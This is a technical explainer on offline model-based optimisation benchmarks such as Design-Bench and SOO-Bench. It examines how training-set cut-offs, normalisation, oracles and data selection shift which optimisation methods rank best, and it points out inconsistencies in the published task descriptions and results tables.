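# Dataset standardisation in machine-learning benchmarks: how training-set cut-offs, scaling and filtering change which optimisation method looks best

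## What offline optimisation is and what its benchmarks hold fixed

Offline model-based optimisation is the search for a high-scoring design using only a fixed dataset of designs that someone has already scored. The design might be a DNA sequence scored by binding strength, a robot's body scored by running speed, or a material's formula scored by the temperature below which the material superconducts. The searcher makes no new measurements, usually because they would be slow, costly or dangerous. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) gathered eight such tasks into *Design-Bench*, now the usual benchmark for these methods, and re-ran the earlier methods on it. Their scores differ from those in the original papers, a difference they attribute to how they standardised the datasets.

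Standardisation here means that every method receives the same records, encoded in the same way, with the same portion held back. Statisticians also use the word for subtracting the mean from a set of numbers and dividing by the standard deviation. That operation can be called z-score normalisation to avoid confusion.

The difference can be large enough to change which method performs best. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) proposed an addition to CbAS (conditioning by adaptive sampling) and tested CbAS with and without it on a dataset of 21,263 superconductors. The best designs averaged 119.8 kelvin with the addition and 103.8 without it. Trabucco and colleagues started from the same 21,263 materials and got 77.9 kelvin with the addition and 93.1 without. This is a rank reversal, in which the order of two methods flips although neither is supposed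 to have changed.

The number of training records can hardly explain the difference in results, since one team trained on 17,015 and the other on 17,010. Fannjiang and Listgarten described each material by 81 physical properties and trained on simulated materials with simulated labels, while Trabucco and colleagues used 86 counts of atoms and the real records. The two teams also used different models to score the final designs and different generative models inside CbAS, so the data may not be the only cause. Trabucco and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time, and they offered their explanation, though plausible, after the fact.

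### The problem

Here x denotes a design and f(x) its true score. No formula for f is known, so the only way to learn f(x) is to build, simulate or look up x. An offline method receives N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where yᵢ is the measured value of f(xᵢ), and returns K new designs. The oracle, which may be a complete table of measurements, a simulator or a trained model, scores these designs only after the method has returned them. Some authors, including Fannjiang and Listgarten, instead use "oracle" for the model that guides the search.

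Methods return a batch of designs because finding the best one with a single guess is very hard. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) add in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that engineers on real projects also make a set of candidates and deploy the best one.

An online method gets the score of each proposal before making the next, so testing designs with uncertain predictions is useful because even a wrong guess provides information. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the offline case as active learning with zero rounds. Offline methods tend to avoid regions where their predictions are uncertain because they get no scores back to learn from.

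A benchmark's builders hold a full collection of scored designs, the hidden dataset, and give the methods only part of it, the visible training set. The cut-off is the rule for choosing which records go into the training set. It usually excludes the best-scoring records, so that there are better designs left to find.

### Why searches go wrong

The obvious approach is to train a model, called a surrogate, on the visible data to predict y from x, and then to look for the design with the highest prediction. The surrogate predicts well for designs like the ones in its training data, but it has to extrapolate for unfamiliar designs, and its errors there can be large in either direction. These errors would do limited harm if the search picked designs at random, but searching for the highest prediction leads towards designs that the surrogate overestimates. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019),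 in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, give the example of a search that ends at protein sequences that would not even fold.

Staying close to the data avoids this problem, but the goal is a design better than any in the dataset, which has to differ from all of them. Improvement is possible when the score has parts that a method can learn separately. Trabucco and colleagues illustrate this with f(a, b) = −a² − b², which is highest at (0, 0). The dataset may contain one design with a good a and a poor b, and another with the reverse. A surrogate that has learned the two contributions can lead the search to combine the good a with the good b, and the result beats everything in the dataset.

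How good a method looks also depends on how far the training data are from the optimum. In a one-dimensional test, Fannjiang and Listgarten varied how widely the training data spread towards the peak of f. Their addition to CbAS helped little when the data held almost no information about the peak or already covered it, and helped more in between. A training-set cut-off sets this same distance, so the choice of cut-off has some influence on which method looks best.

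*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The bound grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the training data. A growing upper bound does not prove that the error itself must grow, although the paper presents it as an intrinsic limit. Its experiment on the Branin function, a two-dimensional test surface with three peaks, does support the claim. With surrogates trained on the worst 60% of designs, the error rose with distance from the data.

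*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an impossibility proof for maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible. With exact access to the scores, a simple greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. A model can learn the scores accurately for most inputs from a reasonable number of samples, but no algorithm that has only such samples can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value. The samples do not reveal the few features that determine where the optimum lies, and the model can be accurate nearly everywhere without them.

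### The methods

Gradient ascent on a surrogate is the simplest method. It starts from good visible designs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the prediction: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f̂(xₜ), where f̂ is the surrogate and η the step size. In Design-Bench it starts from the 128 best visible designs and takes 200 steps. Two variants train five surrogates and maximise either their average prediction or their lowest one. Results vary widely by task. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best scores in the hidden dataset, the plain version reaches 0.977 on a DNA task, TF Bind 8, but only 0.293 on a robot task, Ant, where the best visible design already scores 0.565.

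Two older algorithms search without gradients, using the surrogate's predictions in place of real measurements. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws designs from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the best predictions and reshapes the distribution around them. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and proposes the designs with the largest expected improvement. Both were built for online use, where new measurements expose bad predictions, but no new measurements are available offline. Even so, Trabucco and colleagues found CMA-ES competitive with much more elaborate methods on four of the eight tasks.

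Conservative objective models, or COMs, change the surrogate's training. At each training step, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, starting from visible designs, and collect the points where the ascent ends. The training loss is then

½ · mean of (f̂(x) − y)² + α · (mean prediction at the ascent's end points − mean prediction on the visible data).

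The first term is ordinary regression. The second lowers predictions where a search would go and raises them on the data, and α sets how strongly. The final search also takes 50 steps, to stay in the region where training has lowered the predictions. In Design-Bench, this conservative approach raises the Ant score from 0.293 to 0.944. On the superconductor task it seems to lower the score, from 0.518 with plain gradient ascent to 0.439 with COMs.

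Generative methods model the designs themselves. CbAS trains a model to produce designs resembling the visible ones, then shifts it in stages towards designs whose predicted score passes a rising threshold. It gives more weight to samples that are likely under the original model, which keeps the search near the data. Autofocusing, added by Fannjiang and Listgarten, retrains the surrogate at each stage with more weight on visible records near the current search region. MINs (model inversion networks) learn to map scores to designs, then generate a design for a high score. BONET arranges the visible data into sequences of rising score, trains a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to continue such sequences, and uses it to extend them past the best visible design.

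The normalised MINs scores for three tasks in Design-Bench's main results table are almost certainly a copying error. They match those of gradient ascent on the average surrogate to the last digit, standard deviations included, but the raw scores in the appendix are quite different. On Ant, the raw score is 505.5 for MINs and 48.1 for gradient ascent. Converting the raw MINs score gives about 0.91 instead of the printed 0.445, and Qian and colleagues list 0.906.

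Ranking-based surrogates are trained to put designs in the right order rather than to predict their scores accurately. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, which introduces the method RaM. If a surrogate's output is a strictly increasing function of the true score, both have their maximum at the same design, however wrong the predicted values are. Tan and colleagues trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and measured the prediction error on high-scoring designs outside the training data. The correlation between a surrogate's rank on this error and the rank of its final design was 0.23 on the robot task D'Kitty and −0.24 on TF Bind 8. A measure of how well the surrogate picks out the top designs correlated more strongly, at 0.64 and 0.52.

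By 2026, many new methods were learning whole paths of improvement, often with diffusion models, which generate designs by removing noise step by step. Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Their own path-based diffusion method had the best average rank, 3.1, and a ranking-based method came second with 4.8. They took the scores of 20 of the 24 other methods from an earlier paper, a common practice that is sound only if the protocol has stayed the same. Protocols sometimes differ. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026), for example, covers four tasks with five runs each.

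### What the benchmark fixes

In the original protocol, each method returns 128 candidates per task, the oracle scores them, and the reported figure is the best of the 128, averaged over eight independent runs. Nobody may use the oracle to tune a method's settings. The eight tasks are these:

| Task | Design | Score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence, 8 letters | binding to a chosen protein | complete table |
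| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence, 10 letters | binding to a chosen protein | complete table |
| ChEMBL | molecule, written as a string of symbols | a laboratory measurement of its activity | random forest |
| NAS | layer settings of an image-recognition network | accuracy on test images | training the network |
| Superconductor | 86 counts of atoms | critical temperature | random forest |
| Ant | 60 body measurements of a four-legged robot | running speed | simulator |
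| D'Kitty | 56 body measurements of a four-legged robot | reaching a set location | simulator |
| Hopper | 5,126 weights of a robot's control network | total reward in a simulated run | simulator |

Behind each number in a results table lie five choices, which the data meet in this order.

1. Which records the methods may see. The cut-off belongs here, and so does plain sampling. For TF Bind 10, Qian and colleagues train on 50,000 sequences and *ROOT* (2025), another recent method paper, on 10,000.

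2. How to write down and scale the designs and scores. Trabucco and colleagues encoded superconductors as atom counts because a search over physical properties can end at a list of properties that no real material has. Scaling matters as well. Without z-score normalisation, their gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse on Hopper.

3. Which oracle scores the candidates. A complete table returns an actual measurement. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, returns an estimate, and the quality of the estimate varies: on held-out data the rank correlation with the real scores was about 0.92 for superconductors and 0.71 for ChEMBL.

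4. Which tasks count. Trabucco and colleagues tried two further tasks and dropped them because the methods' scores were too close together to tell apart. Later authors have dropped more. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) leaves out Hopper, citing a fault in how the task normalises its data.

5. How to turn 128 scores into one number. Design-Bench rescales each score by min–max normalisation, that is, to its fraction of the distance between the lowest and highest score in the hidden dataset. The authors also have to settle the candidate percentile, which is whether to report the best candidate (the 100th percentile) or the median one (the 50th). On Ant, CMA-ES has the highest score of the ten methods by its best candidate, 1.214, and the lowest by its median candidate, −0.045.

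## How training-set cut-offs are set and why they favour some methods

To set a cut-off, benchmark builders sort the hidden dataset by score, choose a percentile, and give the methods only the records below it. With 100 designs and a cut-off at the 60th percentile, the methods train on the 60 lowest-scoring designs, and any proposal that scores above the best of those 60 counts as an improvement.

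In the code that Trabucco and colleagues released for Design-Bench, one function call sets the lowest and highest percentile to keep, the maximum number of records, and the rule for sampling them. A learned oracle has its own pair of percentiles. In the example that comes with the code, the methods' data stop at the 80th percentile, while the oracle's run from 0 to 100. The oracle therefore trains on designs withheld from the methods, which gives it some chance of correctly scoring designs better than those in the methods' data.

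### The cut-offs in Design-Bench

Trabucco and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for nearly every task. In this table, the best visible score is min–max normalised, and the headroom is 1 minus that score.

| Task | Records kept, according to the paper | Hidden dataset | Visible training set | Best visible score | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | bottom 50% | 65,792 | 32,898 | 0.439 | 0.561 |
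| TF Bind 10 | no percentile given | 1,048,576 | 50,000 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| ChEMBL | bottom 50% | 1,093 | not stated | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| NAS | bottom 70% | 2,440 | 1,771 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| Superconductor | bottom 80% | 21,263 | 17,010 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Ant | bottom 60% | 25,009 | not stated | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| D'Kitty | bottom 60% | 25,009 | not stated | 0.884 | 0.116 |
| Hopper | all | 3,200 | 3,200 | 1.0 | 0 |

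The percentile is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Superconductor has the smallest share of hidden records apart from Hopper, but the largest gap between its best visible score and the maximum. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) gives the maximum as 185 kelvin, so the best visible score of 0.400 is about 74 kelvin. The hidden fifth of the materials covers the remaining 111 kelvin.

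Ant and D'Kitty have the same cut-off and the same number of records, but D'Kitty has about a quarter of Ant's headroom. On D'Kitty, three of the ten methods in the Design-Bench paper score below 0.884, the score of the best visible design, so returning that design unchanged would have beaten them. The other seven score between 0.889 and 0.949. Results on a benchmark with so little headroom can show which methods do worse than the best visible design, but they don't separate the better methods well.

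A score of 1 is the maximum possible only on some tasks. On the two DNA tasks, nothing can score higher than the best entry in the complete table. On Superconductor and ChEMBL, the random forest averages the scores it trained on, so it cannot predict a value above the highest of them. The simulated robot tasks have no such limit, so CMA-ES could reach 1.214 on Ant.

TF Bind 8's hidden dataset contains every possible sequence and the training cut-off is at the median, so a random sequence has an even chance of beating the best one in the training set. The best of 128 random sequences would on average score higher than about 99% of all sequences. Beating the training data is therefore no achievement on this task, and only the size of the improvement is informative. By contrast, when Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 random designs for several tasks with huge design spaces, the scores were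 generally lower than the best in the dataset.

The source of the hidden designs may also favour some methods. To collect the Ant and D'Kitty data, the builders started from random variations on the default robot, ran CMA-ES for 250 iterations, and restarted it until they had about 25,000 designs. The hidden dataset therefore consists of CMA-ES runs, and a cut-off by score probably removes the later parts of those runs. That could help CMA-ES, or a method like BONET that learns to continue a rising sequence of scores. This is a guess, and CMA-ES's result on Ant is too noisy to settle it, with a standard deviation of 0.732 across eight runs.

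### Where the descriptions and the data disagree

The released Ant and D'Kitty tasks seem to keep the bottom 40% of the 25,009 designs in each task and hide the top 60%. *ROOT*, *Diffusion-BBO* (2024) and the 2024 paper on noise contrastive estimation all list 10,004 designs for each task, which is 40% of 25,009. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) also lists 10,004, although it describes removing the top 40%, which would leave 15,005.

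A mix-up over the settings would explain this. The setting in the code is the highest percentile to keep, so a value of 40 keeps the bottom 40%, but an author could easily misremember 40 as the percentage removed.

The original results probably used the smaller sets too. The Design-Bench paper and the instructions for *design baselines*, the companion code that runs the compared methods, both give best visible scores of 0.565 for Ant and 0.884 for D'Kitty. Lyu and colleagues list the same values in 2026. A cut-off at the 60th percentile would almost certainly have raised them. Unless Lyu and colleagues copied the figures, the mistake is in the paper's wording, and results on the released data can be compared with one another. Anyone who rebuilt the tasks from the paper's description would give the methods 50% more records and a better starting point.

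The ChEMBL task is defined even less consistently. Trabucco and colleagues call the 1,093 molecules the training set in one place and the whole dataset in another, where they then remove the top half. That would leave about 546, but the noise contrastive estimation paper lists 441 training molecules. It also lists 185 possible symbols per position, where Design-Bench has 591. The instructions for the released code describe a ChEMBL task with 40,516 records and a neural network as the oracle. That oracle's rank correlation with real measurements is 0.32, against 0.71 for the random forest in the Design-Bench paper. The two versions are different problems, and the methods rank differently on them. CbAS comes first of nine on the larger version and fourth of the same nine in the paper.

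The remaining mismatches are smaller:

- For NAS, 70% of 2,440 networks is 1,708, and the paper has 1,771, or 72.6%.
- For TF Bind 8, the main text describes the 32,898 sequences as a sample, while the appendix describes them as the bottom half. The best visible score settles the matter, because a random half would almost certainly include a sequence close to 1.
- The paper counts 65,792 sequences of length 8, but only 4⁸ = 65,536 exist. The extra 256 is exactly the number of such sequences that read the same on both strands of DNA. The source file probably lists every sequence next to its partner on the other strand and so counts those 256 twice.
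- For Superconductor, some authors have 17,010 records and others 17,014, perhaps because several materials tie at the 80th percentile.
- The paper's overview table mixes visible sizes (TF Bind 8, NAS) with hidden ones (Superconductor, Ant, D'Kitty).

For TF Bind 10, a more serious question is which end of the scale the cut-off hides. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports that the labels in Design-Bench are differences in binding energy, where a lower value means stronger binding, and flips the sign so that a higher score is better. A cut-off on the unflipped labels would hide the weakest binders and leave the strongest in the training set, so researchers who flip the sign have to apply the cut-off again afterwards. Without the flip, the methods search for sequences that bind badly. Comparing them would still be a valid test of search, but on a different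 task.

It is also unclear how the builders chose the visible sequences for TF Bind 10. The Design-Bench paper mentions only sampling, but the best visible score of 0.467 suggests that they also applied a cut-off, because a random sample of 50,000 from a million sequences would contain about five of the best hundred.

### Bands, samples and slices

Some benchmarks hide both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring designs. In *SOO-Bench*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sample designs evenly from the whole design space, rank them by score, and remove the top n% and bottom m%, so setting both to 25 leaves the middle half. Removing the top makes good designs harder to find, and removing the bottom makes the data sparser. They object that Design-Bench fixes the spread of its data artificially, whereas in practice nobody knows beforehand how narrow a dataset is. Engineers tend to test settings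 they already believe in, so real archives can lack very bad designs as well as very good ones.

A band removes the worst records, which a bottom cut-off keeps. Those records show where designs fail, and a surrogate trained on them can learn to avoid those regions. Without them, the remaining scores may improve smoothly in one direction with no sign of a sharp drop further on. Such drops occur in Design-Bench, where Trabucco and colleagues changed one angle of one leg on a D'Kitty robot, kept everything else constant, and found that small changes could greatly reduce the score.

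A random subsample is a much milder restriction because it keeps the whole range of scores. The best visible record is then usually close to the best hidden one, and the methods mostly have to interpolate. At the other extreme, the builders can show only the poorest 1%, which for Ant would be 250 designs out of 25,009. The methods then lose both the good designs and most of the data. Lowering an ordinary cut-off also removes both, to a lesser degree. Moving it from the 80th percentile to the 40th halves the training set. Users of the released code can separate the two effects by limiting the number of records independently of the percentiles.

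Authors sometimes cut data that someone else has already cut. *Diffusion-BBO* is an online method, so it needs some initial data before it requests measurements. The paper sorts each Design-Bench dataset by score and takes the slice from 25% to 50%. For Ant, it starts from the 10,004 visible designs, which are already the bottom 40% of the full hidden dataset. If the sort runs from low to high, the slice covers roughly the 10th to the 20th percentile of that hidden dataset. A reader who saw only "25% to 50%" would expect much better designs.

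The cut-off can also affect the score directly. One of SOO-Bench's measures is the average true score of the designs a method reaches over T steps, divided by the best visible score. The same search, staying at 0.6 throughout, gets 1.2 if the best visible score is 0.5 and 1.5 if a stricter cut-off lowers the best visible score to 0.4.

### A worked example

Suppose the designs are points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and r is the distance from the centre. A design scores −r², so scores rise towards the centre, except that every design with r below 0.3 fails and scores −1. The best possible score is −0.09, at r = 0.3, the edge of the failing region.

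The points lie evenly over the disc, so r² is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the percentiles follow from that. The failures, which are 9% of the designs, share the lowest score, so the poorest quarter consists of them and the outermost 16% of the disc. The best quarter lies between r = 0.3 and r = 0.58, and the middle half between 0.58 and 0.92.

The first of three methods fits a quadratic surrogate and moves to its maximum. The second takes a single step of 0.2 inwards from the best visible design. The third also moves to its surrogate's maximum, but uses a flexible surrogate that can bend to fit the data.

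| Visible data | Quadratic surrogate | Step of 0.2 | Flexible surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle 50% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 if it continues the trend |
| bottom 75% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.09 at best |
| bottom 50% | −1 | −0.32 | −0.09 at best |

When only the middle half of the data is visible, the quadratic surrogate fits it perfectly, but the surrogate's maximum is at the centre, where the true score is −1. The cautious method starts at r = 0.58 and stops at r = 0.38, where it scores about −0.15. It wins because it stops before reaching the failures.

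When only the top quarter is hidden, the training set includes the failures. A flexible surrogate must then interpolate between r = 0.3 and r = 0.58. It scores −0.09 and beats the cautious method if its predictions follow the trend up to the edge of the failures, but scores about −0.19 and loses if they turn down halfway across the gap. Including the failures therefore makes the rank reversal possible but does not guarantee it.

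The quadratic surrogate does not benefit, because it cannot represent a hill with a hole in the middle and its least-squares fit still slopes upwards towards the centre. But it now puts about 21% of the visible pairs of designs in the wrong order, so a check on the visible data would reveal the problem. On the middle band it ordered every visible pair correctly, and the same check would have found nothing wrong.

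Lowering the cut-off to the median hurts the cautious method most. Its starting point moves out to r = 0.77, and the same step now scores −0.32. The quadratic fit's slope reverses and leads to the rim, which also scores −1. If only the worst 1% of records were visible, they would all be failures with the same score, and no method could learn which direction improves it.

The hole was built into the example, and an example without one would favour the bold methods under every cut-off. Still, the real methods differ in the same respects. For example, plain gradient ascent takes 200 steps and COMs take 50. If the cut-off moves down and the number of steps stays the same, the shorter search is more likely to stop too early, and the longer one travels further through regions without data. MINs have to generate a design for a score higher than any in their training data. That target can be more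 than twice the best training score on Superconductor, but only about 13% above it on D'Kitty. Autofocusing has fewer nearby records to give weight to once the search has moved past the cut-off.

### What the theory shows

In the bound by Lyu and colleagues, a design is near-optimal if its score is within ε of the best possible. The ranking error E is the probability that a surrogate places a random near-optimal design below, or level with, a random one that is not. With probability at least 1 − δ,

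E ≤ Ê + 2R + 3√(log(1/δ) / 2m) + L · (D + C + W).

The terms are as follows:

- Ê is the share of training pairs that the surrogate puts in the wrong order.
- R measures how flexible the family of surrogates is, by how well it can fit random labels.
- m is the number of training records.
- L limits how quickly the ranking loss can change as the designs in a pair move.
- D is the average distance from a near-optimal design to the nearest training data.
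- C depends on how spread out the training data are.
- W is the distance between the designs that are not near-optimal and the training designs that stand in for them.

The proof starts from a standard result in learning theory that the error on the training pairs is close to the error on new pairs drawn in the same way, with the R and m terms bounding the difference. The near-optimal designs come from a different distribution than the training data, so the proof adds a term for the mismatch. If the loss changes no faster than L, this term is at most L times the distance one distribution has to move to become the other. Splitting that distance between the better and worse members of each pair gives D, C and W.

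A cut-off has its effect mostly by changing D. In the disc example, the near-optimal designs, defined as those within 0.07 of the best score, lie between r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. Their average distance from the data is about 0.23 when the middle half is visible. It falls to about 0.05 when only the top quarter is hidden, because the training data then includes the failures too. In both the theory and the example, then, bad records can be valuable.

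Yet a low ranking error does not guarantee a good search. The quadratic surrogate trained on the middle band ranks every near-optimal design correctly against all designs except the failures, so its ranking error is only about 10%. The search still ends at the centre, which has the worst possible score, because the surrogate wrongly predicts the highest score there. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a search that reliably finds the surrogate's maximum, whereas the result of a real search depends on the path it takes.

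The bound also cannot be used to predict which of two methods will perform better. D depends only on the data and the true scores, so it is the same for every surrogate trained on the same visible set. The surrogates differ in Ê, R and L, and L can be large for a neural network. Once the right-hand side exceeds 1, the bound gives no information, since no probability is greater than 1. The bound applies only to methods that rank designs with a surrogate, so it does not cover a method like MINs that generates designs directly from scores.

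Lyu and colleagues claim that, under certain conditions, training a surrogate on rankings provably beats training it on scores. Their argument compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, but a lower upper bound does not imply a lower error. The comparison is also uneven because their bound for regression, as stated, contains no distance term. Leaving that term out makes sense only if the training data cover the near-optimal region, and a cut-off removes the records in that region. Ranking may well be better, as the experiments suggest, but the theorem is weak evidence for it.

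In the paper that introduced distribution-aware ranking (DAR), a surrogate trained on scores flattened the landscape of the Branin function and missed one of its three peaks, while DAR recovered all three. DAR trains mainly on pairs made of one design from the high-scoring part of the visible data and one from the rest, so it applies a second cut-off inside the first. It had the lowest ranking error at every distance tested.

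The error rose as Lyu and colleagues moved the worse designs further from the data while keeping the near-optimal designs fixed, which tests W more directly than D. They kept the cut-off at the worst 60% throughout, so the experiment does not show the effect of changing it. On five Design-Bench tasks with the standard cut-offs, DAR had the best average rank of seven methods (1.6), placing first on both DNA tasks and second on the other three.

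Qian and colleagues, in their paper on learnability, also review impossibility proofs for minimising submodular functions (functions of sets with diminishing returns) and convex functions (functions with a single valley). As with maximum coverage, a model can learn these functions well on average, but samples alone are not enough to optimise them. For convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm with a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a result within much less than 1/2 of the minimum.

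These proofs do not carry over directly to Design-Bench. They fix the distribution of the samples first and then require success on every function in the class. A percentile cut-off selects designs by their score, so the distribution depends on the function and the selection itself reveals information about the scores. Every sequence missing from the TF Bind 8 training set belongs to the better half, so a method designed with knowledge of the cut-off rule could exploit it without training a surrogate, by proposing sequences that are not in the training set.

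Qian and colleagues then propose that it is enough for a surrogate to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits, even if it is wrong nearly everywhere else. They call this algorithm-dependent learnability and prove that it is sufficient in three settings: greedy algorithms for a type of set selection with a size limit, local search for another type without one, and projected gradient descent on convex functions.

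This is the best theoretical account so far of why a cut-off affects methods unequally. Two methods with the same surrogate visit different points, so they need it to be accurate in different places. A method that stays near the visible designs needs accuracy mostly where there are data, while one that moves far above the cut-off needs accuracy where it has no records to train on or check against. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a method can still do well along a path where its surrogate is inaccurate.

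No one can verify the condition from the visible data alone either, because a successful path ends among the hidden designs. In response, Qian and colleagues train on artificial paths of improvement that resemble the route an optimiser would take. Using these paths in three earlier methods, including BONET, improved the results in almost all cases. But the paths consist of visible designs, so with a lower cut-off they end further from the optimum.

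## What happens to the ranking when the cut-off moves

Testing whether a cut-off affects the ranking requires changing only the visible records while keeping the methods, tasks and oracle the same. Few researchers have set out to do this, but several have done it for another purpose, usually to show that a new method copes with scarce or poor data. Their tables allow useful comparisons that they did not always make themselves.

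### The poorest 1% and a random 1%

*ExPT* (Nguyen, Agrawal and Grover, 2023) tested six methods on four Design-Bench tasks, with two small training sets for each task. One set was a random 1% of the visible records, and the other was the 1% with the lowest scores. The two sets were the same size (about 100 records for Ant and D'Kitty, 329 for TF Bind 8 and 500 for TF Bind 10), so they should differ only in quality. Each method returned 256 designs, and the reported scores are averages over three runs.

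On every task, the best design in the random set scores almost as high as the best in the whole visible set (0.563 against 0.565 on Ant, for instance). The best design in the poorest set scores 0.307 on D'Kitty, 0.124 on both Ant and TF Bind 8, and 0.000 on TF Bind 10.

Five of the methods already existed. MINs, COMs and BONET are described above. GP-qEI is a form of Bayesian optimisation that proposes designs in batches. BDI (bidirectional learning) learns mappings in both directions between the visible data and high-scoring designs.

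Nguyen and colleagues developed the sixth method, ExPT. It takes the visible designs without their scores and gives them artificial scores from 1.28 million functions drawn from a Gaussian process. For each function, a transformer receives 100 designs with their artificial scores and learns to generate the designs that belong to 128 other scores. On the real task, the transformer receives the 1% of real records and a target score, and generates designs for that target without further training. The target is the best possible score, which Nguyen and colleagues assume is known.

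The table shows each method's average rank over the four tasks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Median design, random 1% | Median design, poorest 1% | Best design, random 1% | Best design, poorest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPT | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| BONET | 2.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| MINs | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GP-qEI | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| BDI | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| COMs | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

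(The paper prints 4.0 for both MINs and COMs in the first column, which does not follow from its own scores. The values here are recalculated.)

BONET falls from second place to fifth when methods are ranked by their median design, and from second place to last when they are ranked by their best. GP-qEI rises. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that ExPT, MINs and GP-qEI did almost as well with the poorer data and sometimes improved. They suggest that bad records may contain "anti-correlation patterns", which would let a model learn what makes a design bad and look for the opposite.

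### Did GP-qEI use the poorest records at all?

That explanation is reasonable in principle, but it does not fit GP-qEI's scores.

| | D'Kitty | Ant | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the poorest 1% | 0.307 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.000 |
| Best design in the whole visible set | 0.884 | 0.565 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| GP-qEI's median design, poorest 1% | 0.883 | 0.565 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
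| GP-qEI's median design, random 1% | 0.842 | 0.550 | 0.439 | 0.467 |

On all four tasks, GP-qEI's median design scores within 0.001 of the best design in a set that it was not supposed to have, with a standard deviation across runs of at most 0.001. Its best D'Kitty design scores 0.896 and its best Ant design 0.887, with a standard deviation of 0.000, whether it trained on the random records or on the poorest ones. A search that depended on its training scores would be unlikely to reach the same result after training on such different data.

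The most likely explanation is that the search started from the best designs in the whole visible set. Qian and colleagues write in SOO-Bench that the usual offline version of Bayesian optimisation begins by picking the top 1% of designs in the offline dataset. If the code for the comparison took that 1% from Design-Bench's own dataset instead of the reduced one, it would produce these numbers. This is an inference from the scores, and confirming it would require checking the code. If it is right, GP-qEI rose in the ranking mainly because the other methods' scores fell.

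The reversal between BONET and MINs remains with GP-qEI left out, as BONET's average rank by median goes from 2.3 to 3.8 and MINs' from 3.1 to 2.5. In the poorest set, BONET learns to extend rising sequences that stop at very low scores. Its median D'Kitty design scores 0.310, just above the best record it trained on. BDI's median design scores 0.309. MINs generate designs directly from a target score, so they don't have to climb from a low starting point.

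Nguyen and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates this difference better. Their variant of ExPT, TNP-ED, has a similar network and uses the same artificial training functions, but it predicts scores from designs and then searches by gradient ascent from the best labelled records. On D'Kitty with the random 1%, the median design scores 0.902 for ExPT and 0.770 for TNP-ED. With the poorest 1%, the scores are 0.922 and 0.309. ExPT leads in both cases, but the gap grows from 0.13 to 0.61 because TNP-ED never moves far from its starting points.

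ExPT's first place calls for some caution. The poorest setting hides the scores of 99% of the visible records, but ExPT still trains on their designs, so it has information about what the better robots look like. It also receives the best possible score as its target. A cut-off that removed the designs too would be a harder test.

The two DNA tasks add little to the comparison. The TF Bind 8 cut-off is at the median of all sequences, so a batch of random sequences would have a median score of about 0.439. MINs' 0.437 on the poorest data is therefore about what random sampling would give, while ExPT's 0.552 is a real improvement. On TF Bind 10, the 500 poorest sequences all score 0.000 to three decimals, so the labels contain almost no information about which sequences are better. The six methods' medians lie between 0.454 and 0.489, yet this task counts for a quarter of every average rank.

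The paper also reports each method's mean score, but some of the means are hard to believe. On Ant with the poorest data, GP-qEI has a median of 0.565 and a mean of 0.018. Half of its 256 designs score at least the median, so the other half would have to average about −0.53 or lower. That is below the worst of the 25,009 hidden designs by about half the distance between the worst and the best. MINs and COMs show similar gaps. Many of the proposed robots may have failed badly in the simulator, or the means and medians may be scaled differently.

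### Hiding the worst records

In SOO-Bench, Qian and colleagues varied the visible data more systematically. They ran the same methods under ten settings, which differ in how many of the best and worst records they hide. The tasks are planned space missions: Cassini 2 to Saturn, a shorter and a full version of Messenger to Mercury, and Rosetta to a comet. A design is a list of 18 to 26 numbers, such as the launch date and the times between planetary flybys. The score is the negative of the total change in velocity that the spacecraft needs, so −50 is better than −100. Each figure below is the best score among 128 designs after 50 search steps, averaged over eight runs.

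Five of the settings hide only the best records, from the top 50% down to the top 10%. On Cassini 2, the best visible score improves from −357 to −136 as fewer records are hidden, but the final scores change little. CMA-ES stays between −53 and −61, and Bayesian optimisation between −91 and −104. ARCOO, which trains a second model to estimate how risky a design is and takes smaller steps where the risk is high, stays between −59 and −64. The ranking also changes little. Of the four leading methods, Bayesian optimisation is always last on Cassini 2 and ARCOO is always last on the full Messenger task.

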